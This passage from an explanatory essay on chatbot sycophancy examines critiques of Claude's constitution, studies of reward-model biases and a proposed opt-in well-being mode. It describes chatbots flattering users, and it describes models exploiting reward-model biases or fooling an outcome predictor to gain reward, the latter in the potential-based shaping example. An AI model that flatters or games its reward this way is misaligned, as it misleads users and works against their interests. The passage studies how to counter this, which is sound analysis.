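Anthropic's judgment, as one of its models interprets it, therefore replaces the user's. Nobody has to ask users what they would endorse on reflection, even though the answer depends on them. Askell and colleagues try to limit this danger by telling Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and by describing paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful. But they also call Claude central to Anthropic's commercial success, so the company earns money from people's reliance on Claude while also deciding how much reliance is healthy.

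The Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* objects to comparing Claude to a senior professional, because a professional can lose a license or be sued for bad judgment and Claude can't. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany asks how loyalty to Anthropic would affect Claude's answers when users want to compare Claude with competing products.

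A model that applies principles may also have biases that a chatbot can learn to exploit. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and still found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language models acting as judges for five such biases, including vagueness and jargon, and found that the models' preferences conflicted with those of most human raters in 39.4% of evaluations. Neither study tested Anthropic's system, so their results don't show how well Claude applies its constitution. Askell and colleagues say that Claude's behavior might not always match the constitution.

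### An opt-in mode for long-term well-being

In *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want users to have more say in which objective applies to them. They call on companies to offer at least one widely accessible, optional mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being. Ordinary preference training would remain the default for work such as coding and summarizing.

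In the new mode, users would also choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks the problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. If the chatbot disagreed, it would briefly explain why, referring to the user's goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or switch modes.

Training such a mode runs into what researchers call the credit-assignment problem. If someone regrets a decision six weeks and 200 replies later, it's hard to tell which replies were to blame. Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal at increasing cost:

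- Scores for single replies, based on behavior that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. Researchers would still have to check that these scores predict real outcomes.
- A model that predicts the eventual outcome from part of a conversation, so that each reply gets some feedback.
- Comparisons of whole conversations by how they ended, for example with less regret. These avoid having to judge each reply, but someone has to collect the outcomes.

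A model could learn to exploit a predictor of outcomes, but potential-based shaping can limit this. The reward for each reply is the change in the predicted outcome, and the real outcome replaces the last prediction at the end. Suppose the prediction starts at 0.5 and a flattering reply raises it to 0.8, for a reward of 0.3. If the real outcome is 0.2, the final correction is −0.6 and the total reward is −0.3. The total depends only on the first prediction and the real outcome, so the model gains nothing overall by fooling the predictor. If the real outcome is never measured, however, the model keeps the 0.3.

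Anderson and colleagues respond to the charge of paternalism by saying that people would choose the mode, see what it is for, and be able to leave it at any time. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people, and want outsiders to be able to check these too. They also respond to critics who say that following people's lives for weeks is intrusive, arguing that the follow-up should be voluntary and minimal, and that companies already train on engagement without anyone checking its long-run effects.

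The larger weakness of an opt-in mode may be that few people would use it, just as few use the controls on social media platforms. Many participants in the sycophancy experiments thought the flattering chatbot was fair, so the people who most need a franker adviser may see no reason to choose one.

### Year-long tests and business incentives

Finding out whether any of these measures works takes time. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* recommends that platforms continuously run holdout experiments, in which a group of users doesn't receive design changes for 12 months or more. Platforms would have to publish the overall results and let an independent auditor check them. They would also have to offer at least one feed designed for long-term value and make such a feed the default for minors.

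Short tests would have given misleading results for the Facebook and YouTube changes whose effects later reversed. Yet the Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that a single platform may run thousands of short tests a year, and that most platforms don't run holdouts longer than three months.

Chatbots would need a different experimental design, because keeping people on a year-old model would deny them a much more capable one and make it hard to separate the effects of better skills from those of more flattery. A company could instead train two versions of each new model, one with the reward from users and one without, and keep a random group on the version without it all year. It would also have to measure something other than retention, such as loneliness or regret, because retention would only show which version is better at bringing people back.

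Companies have financial reasons not to do this. Stray told Hendrix that they rank by engagement because it keeps users. Advertisers pay for large audiences, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in use. Anderson and colleagues point out that chatbot companies that charge by usage or set retention targets benefit when people keep talking, even when a shorter conversation would serve those people better. The first company to make its chatbot franker risks losing users to a more flattering competitor.

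Subscriptions may help, because people keep paying only if they find the product worth its price. The Knight-Georgetown Institute cites LinkedIn and the dating app Hinge, whose paying users want a better career or a lasting relationship. But a company can also charge a monthly fee for a companion chatbot, and it may lose a lonely subscriber who makes friends.
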